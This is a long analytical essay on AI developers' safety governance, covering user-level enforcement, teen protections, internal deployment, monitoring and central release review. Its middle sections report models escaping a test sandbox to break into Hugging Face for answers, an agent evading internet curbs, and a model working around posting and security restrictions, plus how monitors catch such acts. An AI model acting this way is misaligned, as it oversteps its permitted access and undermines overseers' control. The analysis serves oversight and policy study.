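OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers GPT-5 and later models, explains how enforcement works when a customer has customers of its own. OpenAI may first delay an answer while it runs more checks. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If such requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

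Suppose a tutoring company has 50,000 students and one of them keeps asking how to make a toxin. With each request it sends to OpenAI, the company can include a "safety identifier", a stable code that stands for one student without revealing the student's name. OpenAI can then block only that student. Without identifiers, it can act only against the whole company, which could cut off the other 49,999 students too.

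OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. They also depend on the company using them to stop a blocked student from opening a new account, and they do not carry over automatically between OpenAI's APIs. A mistaken block is hard to correct because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Customers with zero retention must also make sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

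### Users under 18

OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts are under 18. Astra's system card lists tighter limits on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, and access to age-restricted goods. The model should not engage in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI trained Astra to follow these rules and also adds product features such as content limits, break reminders, and parental controls.

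Age prediction will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. In a hypothetical app with a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, a system might identify 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the adults. It would then apply the adult rules to 10,000 minors and the restrictions for minors to 45,000 adults. A more cautious setting would protect more minors but restrict more adults.

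A company that runs a product on OpenAI's API is usually better placed than OpenAI to know a user's age. In March 2026, OpenAI published safety policies for teenagers that developers can add to their prompts, according to Endigest's *Safety Articles*. These policies can help protect younger users only in products whose developers choose to add them.

OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour with minors while the under-18 protections were on. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. These results provide little evidence of how Astra would behave with a teenager using another company's app without those protections.

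These rules are separate from the safety frameworks for catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum limits its guidance on frontier safeguards to weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Harm to teenagers usually happens in separate conversations, and each case falls far below that threshold.

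The separation is practical because a capability threshold would be a poor trigger for these safeguards. A model does not need advanced abilities to encourage an eating disorder. OpenAI also ran the under-18 tests on GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, which improved on its predecessor in five of the six categories. The drawback of the separation is that the Preparedness Framework sets no score on these tests at which OpenAI must withhold a release.

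### Tests of the same model on different surfaces

Researchers have begun to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on where it is deployed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two OpenAI models in ChatGPT and through the API, tracking eight behaviours during conversations. The older model, GPT-4o, showed nearly twice the average intensity of negative behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5's behaviour differed much less between the two and was somewhat worse in ChatGPT.

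A developer therefore can't test the API and apply a standard correction for the app. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of four models' protective responses, supports this. All four models showed "safety confirmation", roughly checking that the person is safe, in at least one version of the consumer interface, but none did so in thirty responses through the API. Zero in thirty is still consistent with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent, so the behaviour is uncommon through the API but may still occur.

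*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found that seven models gave less hostile answers to personality questionnaires through the API than through the apps, although apps might be expected to have stronger restrictions. Questionnaires are weak evidence of how a model treats real users, but the result is another reason not to assume that the app is always milder.

The cause of such differences is harder to find. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT and the API, with web search on and off. The researchers deliberately left each surface's hidden instructions and moderation unchanged, so the results reflect what people get but cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the moderation. Personalisation is a further complication. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026)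 cites earlier work in which identical prompts produced different answers in real users' accounts.

For coding agents, the surrounding software, or harness, can determine whether a task ends in harm. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested models in the same three harnesses. Weaker models often caused harm in all three, while stronger models could cause harm in one but not another. High ability also did not guarantee safety. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max both passed 97.2 per cent of the tasks that measured ability alone, but the success rates of attacks on them differed by 39.3 percentage points.

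Some developers now test their models on more than one surface. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes 88 sets of chat tests and 311 tasks for agents that use browsers, files and code. Because the chat tests and agent tasks differ, comparing their scores can't establish how much the surface itself changed the model's behaviour.

Evidence about catastrophic risks is scarcer. OpenAI provides one of the few examples, a comparison of Astra in Codex and in Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. The safeguards blocked 92 per cent of requests for exploit development and red-teaming in both products. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5 per cent in Dots and 85 per cent in the baseline configuration. Both products belong to OpenAI and use the same safeguards, so the similar results do not show how well those safeguards would work in a harness built by an API customer.

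OpenAI also designed new tests around the way people would use Dots. In one, the agent had to remember the limits of its authority while working through a series of related tasks. When OpenAI increased the number of intermediate tasks from five to ten, the share of runs with a flagged violation rose from 8.6 to 19.7 per cent. None of the violations was severe, but a short test in a chat window would not have shown the increase.

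## Rules for training and for use inside the company

AI developers first wrote their safety frameworks around public release because they mostly had misuse by the public in mind, such as a novice trying to make a poison or a criminal trying to break into a bank. A company's own staff are few and known to it, and early chatbots acted only when someone typed a question. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still follows this pattern. Models at the High level need safeguards before deployment, but only models at the Critical level also need them during development.

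That approach is less suitable for agents. An agent can write and run code for hours while it is still in training, and a model that staff use every day may be able to reach the company's source code and the experiments that shape the model's successor. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported in July 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

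Inside the company, misuse by outsiders matters less, but unauthorised action by the model matters at least as much as when customers use the model. A dishonest employee or an intruder could still plan an attack with one of the helpful-only models that researchers use in testing.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, using versions without guardrails. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose systems held the answers to the test. Speaking to Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't even passengers.

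OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to its own experiment. Its monitoring had focused on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model had tools.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity with its newer monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This suggests that staff would have had ample time to step in, although a known incident is an easy test.

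OpenAI stopped several kinds of work over the next three months, for different reasons.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
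| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Need for a safer training environment and more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
| Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | Possible Critical rating, announced on 7 August | As each workload met the rules |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet on 20 September | After 11 days |

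The hold on Astra was separate from the response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that Astra played no part in the July incident, but that new tests meant the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development at that level. It had no equivalent rule for the two models that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not rated either of them Critical, so the company had to decide for itself how long to pause their training.

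The September incident showed that the first round of repairs was not enough, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). An agent that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the run was shut down manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

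Under a rule OpenAI set in August for its most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If the September alert was in that category, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

The company has since built a central system for stopping research workloads. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if it fails itself. This should remove technical delays, but staff still have to decide to use it.

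### What the monitoring costs

By late October, OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as staff use of Codex. In August it had estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce answers or actions, as opposed to adjusting its weights.

Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates the share if "the machine" means all of OpenAI's computing power. For example, if a company uses 400 of its 1,000 processors for inference that it monitors, and the monitoring takes another 80, then monitoring uses 8 per cent of the total.

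OpenAI noted that the computing power needed for monitoring varies substantially between workloads. It also grows as agents do more work, so a company short of processors has a reason not to monitor tasks that look safe. Before July, OpenAI was choosing which workloads to monitor in this way, and it misjudged the one that turned out to need monitoring.

### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI set out how its protections change as a model moves from research to internal and then external deployment. A model needs to pass a safety review before each move.

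| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most | What the next step requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring | A review finding that the protections are sufficient for use by staff |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, and the company's messages, code and infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring | A review finding that they are sufficient for use by customers |
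| External deployment | Tools and data that customers connect | Alignment, monitoring and the blocking of misuse | Continued monitoring |

During research, OpenAI does not yet know how far it can trust a model, so it limits what the model can access. It uses several barriers so that a single fault should not let an agent escape, and it has its strongest models continually check these barriers for gaps. It also measures "monitorability", which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

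In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet make its own safety cases as rigorous as those in these industries.

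The September incident shows why even an imperfect safety case is useful. OpenAI's case for that run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was correct. Because OpenAI had written both down, it could tell which part of the argument had failed, and it halted similar work that depended on the same assumption. It also decided not to resume training that model.

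Isolation offers less protection once staff start using a model for practical work, because the model needs access to other systems to be useful. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November post, lists resources staff can let the model use, including the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At this stage, OpenAI focuses on preventing the model from bypassing restrictions or sending confidential data to unauthorised places.

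External deployment adds the risk of hostile users, so OpenAI also needs refusals, misuse classifiers and the access tiers it uses for Astra. Otherwise, internal and external controls can be much alike. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's controls on staff use of those models resemble the external ones.

The reviews involve judgement as well as test scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that decisions about training and deployment also draw on observations from internal use, controlled experiments and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. This lets reviewers respond to problems that no test covers, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model passed comfortably or only just.

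### Failures that only internal use revealed

OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored use of a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that this internal use exposed unwanted behaviour that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

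In one case, staff asked the model to improve a method for training small language models and to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions, which called for submissions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that blocked it from posting there. Earlier models had given up when blocked. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several used it in record-setting entries.

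In another case, the model got round a security control through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. It openly told the user what it was doing. A safeguard that approves or blocks one action at a time is poorly suited to this behaviour, and tests with short tasks give a model little opportunity to show it.

OpenAI withdrew the model from staff and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
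- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can pause it.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

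This is good evidence for giving a new model to a few monitored staff before anyone else. But one of the failures became public during this stage, which was meant to be internal, so before the first employee uses the model, a company also needs strong restrictions and a way to stop it.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for withdrawing the model and publishing its account, but objected to the remedy. If a model tends to work around restrictions whenever they obstruct its task, fixing each failure as it appears could leave that tendency in place. OpenAI's memory training addressed one likely cause, since the model got worse at remembering instructions as tasks grew longer. But forgetting can't explain the second case, because the model deliberately avoided the control.

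Internal use is also a limited test of what customers will experience. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that its researchers' work differs from other people's. For example, a model's good behaviour while debugging training code is little evidence of how it would handle a hospital's patient records.

### The unfinished rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

In August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework and planned to combine the safeguards for training and deployment in one policy. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework for its safety-case practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines OpenAI had published by then covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

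The November account covers all three stages, but version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is still in force, and OpenAI used that version's thresholds to rate GPT-6.2. The practice OpenAI describes is therefore stricter than its formal policy, which is better than the reverse. However, OpenAI can change the practice without amending the framework, and an employee who thinks the company has broken its own rules has less formal policy to cite.

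Rewriting the framework is particularly important for AI self-improvement, the risk that models will speed up the development of more capable models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally at the High level for this risk. Customers can also use it for AI research, but OpenAI's own staff have the code and computing power to build its successor. A new version of the framework could make clear that a High rating for this risk requires safeguards from the first day staff use the model for research.

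### Meta's internal-use reports

Meta promises to assess regularly whether staff use of its frontier models could lead to a catastrophe. It records the results in an internal-use risk report, which draws on monitoring and tests designed for internal threats. Meta gives "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate". Some laws now impose similar duties. Meta also promises faster updates if dangerous capabilities rise at an unprecedented rate.

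Meta does not say how often "regularly" means, and it does not promise to publish these reports. If Meta later releases a model, the public may learn about risks from its internal use, because the model's preparedness report must include evidence of them. The framework does not require a public report on a model that only Meta's staff use.

Meta's approach produces a record of the risk, while OpenAI's stages are meant to keep a model from advancing until it passes a review. Meta also has rules that can restrict development, but they apply mainly to models it rates critical.

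### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic's August risk report treated staff use as the more worrying setting for some kinds of misaligned behaviour. On 30 November, Dario Amodei added a rule that after Anthropic trains a new frontier model, its staff must wait 14 days before using it for capabilities research, though they can use it for safety work immediately.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that, in the same essay, Amodei recommended a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. Earlier in November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

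The wait delays research by much less than 14 days, because staff can continue working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20 per cent faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so they would lose about 2.3 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by 10 to 15 days. The larger benefit of waiting is probably the time to find problems before the model helps develop its successor.

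How well the two-week wait works depends on how Anthropic uses the model during it. OpenAI saw its long-running model's worst behavior during real work, so Anthropic would learn little from leaving a model idle. The exemption for safety work gives staff a reason to use the model, but a misaligned model could do damage during that work, for example by biasing the tests staff use to decide whether it is safe. The wait slows self-improvement but does little by itself to prevent sabotage, so Anthropic still needs monitoring and restricted access.

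### What outsiders can verify

The Hugging Face break-in had a victim outside OpenAI, and the GitHub submission was visible to anyone. But most failures inside an AI company leave no public trace, so outsiders depend on the company to report them.

System cards help a little. According to the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 each have a section on internal deployment. However, a system card normally comes out with a public release, after staff have already been using the model. OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first *external* release at High for self-improvement, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

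Outside assessors with access to internal records could do better. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether the company follows its stated practices (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

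One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine OpenAI's claims that its models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo plans to publish two reports. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Another assessor, Transluce, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

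Mowshowitz welcomed the projects but argued that they fall well short of employee-level access, and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the arrangements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Apollo may be able to test whether monitoring works, but nobody in this first group is responsible for checking, for example, whether staff pause a run within 30 minutes of a serious alert.

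Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Anthropic's delay in training its next model is harder for the public to check, because only the company knew the original start date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint but accepts that some delay probably happened. Anthropic had also disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

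The same blog argues that the 14-day wait is weak because Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. An assessor with access to usage logs could check which model ran each job and when. Deciding which jobs count as safety research would take more judgement. For instance, when OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions better, it made the model safer and probably more useful too.

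## Who reviews releases centrally, and how

A developer with many products can let each product team judge its own releases, or send the important ones to a single company-wide body or officer. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google all use some form of central review for catastrophic risks. The reviewers are few and senior, and work mainly from reports that other staff write.

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of its steps, so GPT-6 Astra is a useful release to follow. The internal reports on Astra are not public, but the Preparedness Framework describes what such reports should contain.

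### Astra's route through OpenAI's review

Under OpenAI's framework, staff first write a Capabilities Report, which compiles the results of the automated tests and notes anything that should affect how readers interpret them. They submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation such as a laboratory study.

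OpenAI needed that slower kind of evidence for Astra because ordinary tests only approximate attacks on well-defended real systems. It ran further tests before rating the model Critical.

The second document, the Safeguards Report, begins with the planned deployment. Staff list each plausible way this deployment could lead to severe harm and match it with safeguards. For each safeguard, they choose a measure of how well it works and the result it has to reach. They also assess the residual risk and state any notable limitations of their evidence.

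The table below shows roughly how the safeguards OpenAI has described for Astra would fit this form. The third column gives the kind of evidence a reviewer could ask for.

| How harm could happen | Safeguards | Evidence that they work | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for an exploit | Refusal training, classifiers, account limits | Red-team attacks on the finished product | New jailbreaks may appear after launch |
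| A thief takes over a trusted account | Hardware security keys, monitoring | Testers' attempts to take over accounts | The real owner can still misuse the account |
| The agent exceeds its instructions | Misalignment monitor | Share of planted violations that it catches | A harmful action may finish before the monitor reacts |
| An intruder steals the weights | Encryption, strict access limits | Simulated break-ins | A stolen copy runs without the other safeguards |

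OpenAI can make different safety arguments for two groups of users of the same model. Its framework allows three main claims about malicious users: that they cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access will not misuse it. For the public version of Astra, it has to rely on the first two. For vetted defenders in Daybreak Blue, it can also use the third, so reviewers need evidence about the vetting.

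OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse earlier ones, but someone has to check that those safeguards are still sufficient. Dots, for example, runs on the existing Astra model, but it is an always-on agent, so it has more opportunities to exceed its instructions than a chatbot that stops after each answer.

The Safety Advisory Group then considers the model's capability, the threat model, the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend deployment, request more evidence about the safeguards, or propose different deployment conditions or stronger protections. It tries to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This makes sense when a small change would solve the problem, but it requires the safety reviewers to consider how much their requests would disrupt the launch.

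For Astra, the group also had to help decide what safeguards would be good enough, as well as whether Astra met that standard, because the framework contains no Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, it expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level while the 2025 text was still in force. The rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI introduced stricter security rules in August and later described Astra's safeguards at length, which may be the specification the rule calls for.

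### Advice without a veto

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes final decisions within the group.

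The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above them. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 to oversee major model releases, among other things (OpenAI, 2025). The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI gave the committee 90 days for its first review of safety practices, and the committee listed independent governance first among the areas in its recommendations. In Europe, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees these risks.

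The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the agreements behind OpenAI's corporate restructuring strengthen this oversight. The for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation and can require the company to reduce risks, but it can do so before a launch only if it learns about the problem in time.

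The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which also scores companies on governance, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. One argument for this change is that a chief executive is responsible for revenue and competition as well as safety, and feels the effects of a delay immediately. However, a veto would give a panel of employees the final say and could make it harder to hold any one person responsible for a bad decision. It would also limit leadership's influence less than it seems to, as long as leadership chooses the panel's members every year.

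OpenAI could instead require the board's consent whenever leadership goes against the group's advice. Currently, the public might not learn of a disagreement, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but not what the group recommended. Employees can request a summary of the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult. The model was less likely to give up than its predecessors, so OpenAI held back a product that was more useful in at least one respect.

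This is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a launch, but weaker evidence about the Safety Advisory Group's role. Jain's explanation was about the model's everyday behavior, not a capability threshold, and OpenAI did not say which body made the decision. In its November account of the safety reviews between research, internal use and release, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The Preparedness Framework is firmer and makes the group responsible for assessing every deployment the framework covers.

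### Meta's two descriptions of who decides

Meta's "centralized review process" involves senior decision-makers throughout a model's development and use. Engineers, lawyers, security staff and policy specialists can contribute to the risk assessment. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign the model's pre-safeguard risk rating. Once the safeguards are in place, the research or product teams review the residual risk, joined by reviewers from other disciplines "as needed".

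Meta's framework gives two slightly different accounts of who makes the final decision. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve the model, request more testing or require more safeguards. In another, the Director manages the process and deployment follows "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer".

The difference matters only if the Director and the Chief AI Officer disagree or one acts alone. If the Director approves a release while the Chief AI Officer is away, the approval is valid under the first passage but incomplete under the second. If the Director wants another month of tests and the Chief AI Officer wants to launch, it is unclear under the first passage whose decision counts. In practice the Chief AI Officer would probably prevail, as the Director's supervisor. Meta could remove the doubt by requiring both to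 approve, which would also give the Director a real veto.

Meta has a second, mandatory layer of review for new launches across the company, not only frontier models. Before a launch, this review must show that the risks are sufficiently mitigated and verify that the mitigations are in place. Verification could catch a problem that the model's safety assessment missed. For example, a model might pass that assessment with a classifier switched on, and then reach one app with the classifier misconfigured.

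Both layers fit into what Meta calls "Lines of Defense", a way of dividing responsibility that is common in banking. In the usual version, the team that builds a product manages its risks, specialist risk and compliance staff set rules and challenge the team's work, and internal auditors check both. Meta does not name a team for each line in its framework. An internal governance function periodically reviews Meta's risk management and oversees product teams' compliance, and the board oversees compliance as a whole.

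Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they choose. Every report will go to the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, even if it alleges that the Chief AI Officer approved a model improperly. Meta promises protection from retaliation, but it would be better if reports did not go to the person they concern.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports and their outside reviewers

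Anthropic gives much of this work to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, interprets the framework in unclear cases, and checks that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it.

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with this feedback. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development.

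The officer therefore shares the decision, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. How much this matters depends on how willing the officer is to refuse the chief executive. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree.

After approving a report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Normally neither body has to approve the report, but both must give explicit approval when a decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

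The extra check is meant to keep comparisons with rivals from justifying a gradual rise in risk. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. But the framework does not require anyone beyond the usual decision-makers to approve the change.

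Anthropic also plans to have outsiders publish reviews of its Risk Reports. The policy requires a full external review only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Review could therefore be optional even for an extremely capable model if the redactions were minor, though readers could then examine most of the argument themselves.

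Since Anthropic changed the policy in April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers need relevant expertise and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see the report with almost nothing removed and may publish criticism of the risk assessment, the redactions or Anthropic's conduct.

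However, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision, so a critical review could lead them to change it but would not have informed it. Anthropic hopes to complete external reviews before the board and the trust receive a report, and may require this later.

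Anthropic may also release models between Risk Reports, so the main central check on an ordinary launch is the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, supported by the evidence in the system card.

### Google's unnamed reviewers

Google requires an assessment of residual risk when a model reaches one of its capability levels. For the more serious levels, called Critical Capability Levels, staff must also write a safety case. Google can then release the model to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. For risks from misalignment and automated AI research, the same rule covers high-risk uses inside the company.

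This is a clear gate before release. If later evidence materially changes a safety case, staff must send the new version back for review. But the framework does not identify the governance function, its members or whether they are independent of the team launching the model, so an outsider can check whether a safety case is required but cannot tell who has the authority to reject it. Google describes its structure only in general terms, as legal, compliance and safety reviews with a way to escalate problems.

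The table compares the four arrangements.

| Role | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Safety staff | Staff under the Director of Alignment and Risk | Internal specialists | Staff not named |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Reviewers from several disciplines | Internal critics and, usually, outside experts | Internal and outside experts as needed |
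| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief AI Officer or, in one passage, the Director | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unnamed governance function |
| Can overrule | Board | Not specified, though the board has oversight | Board and trust, when marginal risk is central | Not specified |
| Checks afterwards | Board committee and a yearly framework assessment | Internal governance function | Yearly outside check of procedure, and some external reviews | Yearly review of adherence |

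Each year, outside reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. A company could therefore follow every step, make a bad decision and still pass. The check is still useful because reviewers can find a missing approval more easily than they can settle an argument about catastrophic risk.

### How central review keeps standards alike

Suppose a company offers one model through four products, and each product team has a 10 per cent chance of approving safeguards that are too weak. If the teams make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one product has weak safeguards is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, and an attacker needs only one such product. A central reviewer who makes a single decision for all four products lowers the chance to 10 per cent, even if the reviewer is just as likely to make a mistake as each team.

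However, a mistake by the central reviewer weakens all four products at once. Central review makes standards more consistent, but it improves them only if the reviewers have enough time, information and independence.

Common thresholds and forms help reviewers compare products. Every OpenAI team that needs a Safeguards Report has to answer the same questions, so a reviewer can notice that one team tested its classifier against adaptive attacks and another used a fixed list of old prompts. The two products can have different safeguards, but their teams have to explain the difference.

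Precedent helps in a similar way. Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies', and uses their results to anticipate risks and suitable safeguards. OpenAI reuses safeguards that earlier deployments have tested. But a central reviewer who relies on precedent can repeat an old mistake or apply a decision where it doesn't fit. For instance, OpenAI's misalignment monitor can stop Astra in Codex but does not run in the Chat Completions API. A reviewer who cited the Codex approval for a Chat Completions product would be relying partly on a safeguard the product lacks.

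Reviewers also need to be independent of the product. A product manager's bonus or reputation may depend on the launch date, while a central reviewer can reject a product without losing their job. None of the four frameworks fully guarantees this independence. OpenAI's group consists of leaders from different functions, and its framework does not exclude people with an interest in a launch. At Meta, the research and product teams help review residual risk.

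A company that records exceptions can later check when it departed from its own rules. OpenAI documents the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Anthropic must report noteworthy changes and deviations from the safeguards described in its previous Risk Report.

Anthropic published one of the more useful lists of this kind in October 2024, after its policy's first year. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late and replaced some of the test tasks the policy specified, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests had omitted basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step, and one set was not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these problems posed minimal risk.

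The missing elicitation methods were probably more serious than the three-day delay, because they could have made a model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic used the extra three days to improve its elicitation, so meeting the deadline might have produced worse evidence. It then relaxed several of the rules it had missed. Some of them were unrealistic, but a company that relaxes a rule after every exception will eventually be complying fully with a weaker policy. Publishing the list of exceptions lets outsiders judge whether the changes corrected unrealistic rules or weakened the policy.

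### A trial in India without approval

An early failure involved the Deployment Safety Board, through which OpenAI and Microsoft were supposed to jointly review powerful new models before release. In a 2023 statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described the board alongside its Preparedness Framework and said it expected the roles of both to evolve.

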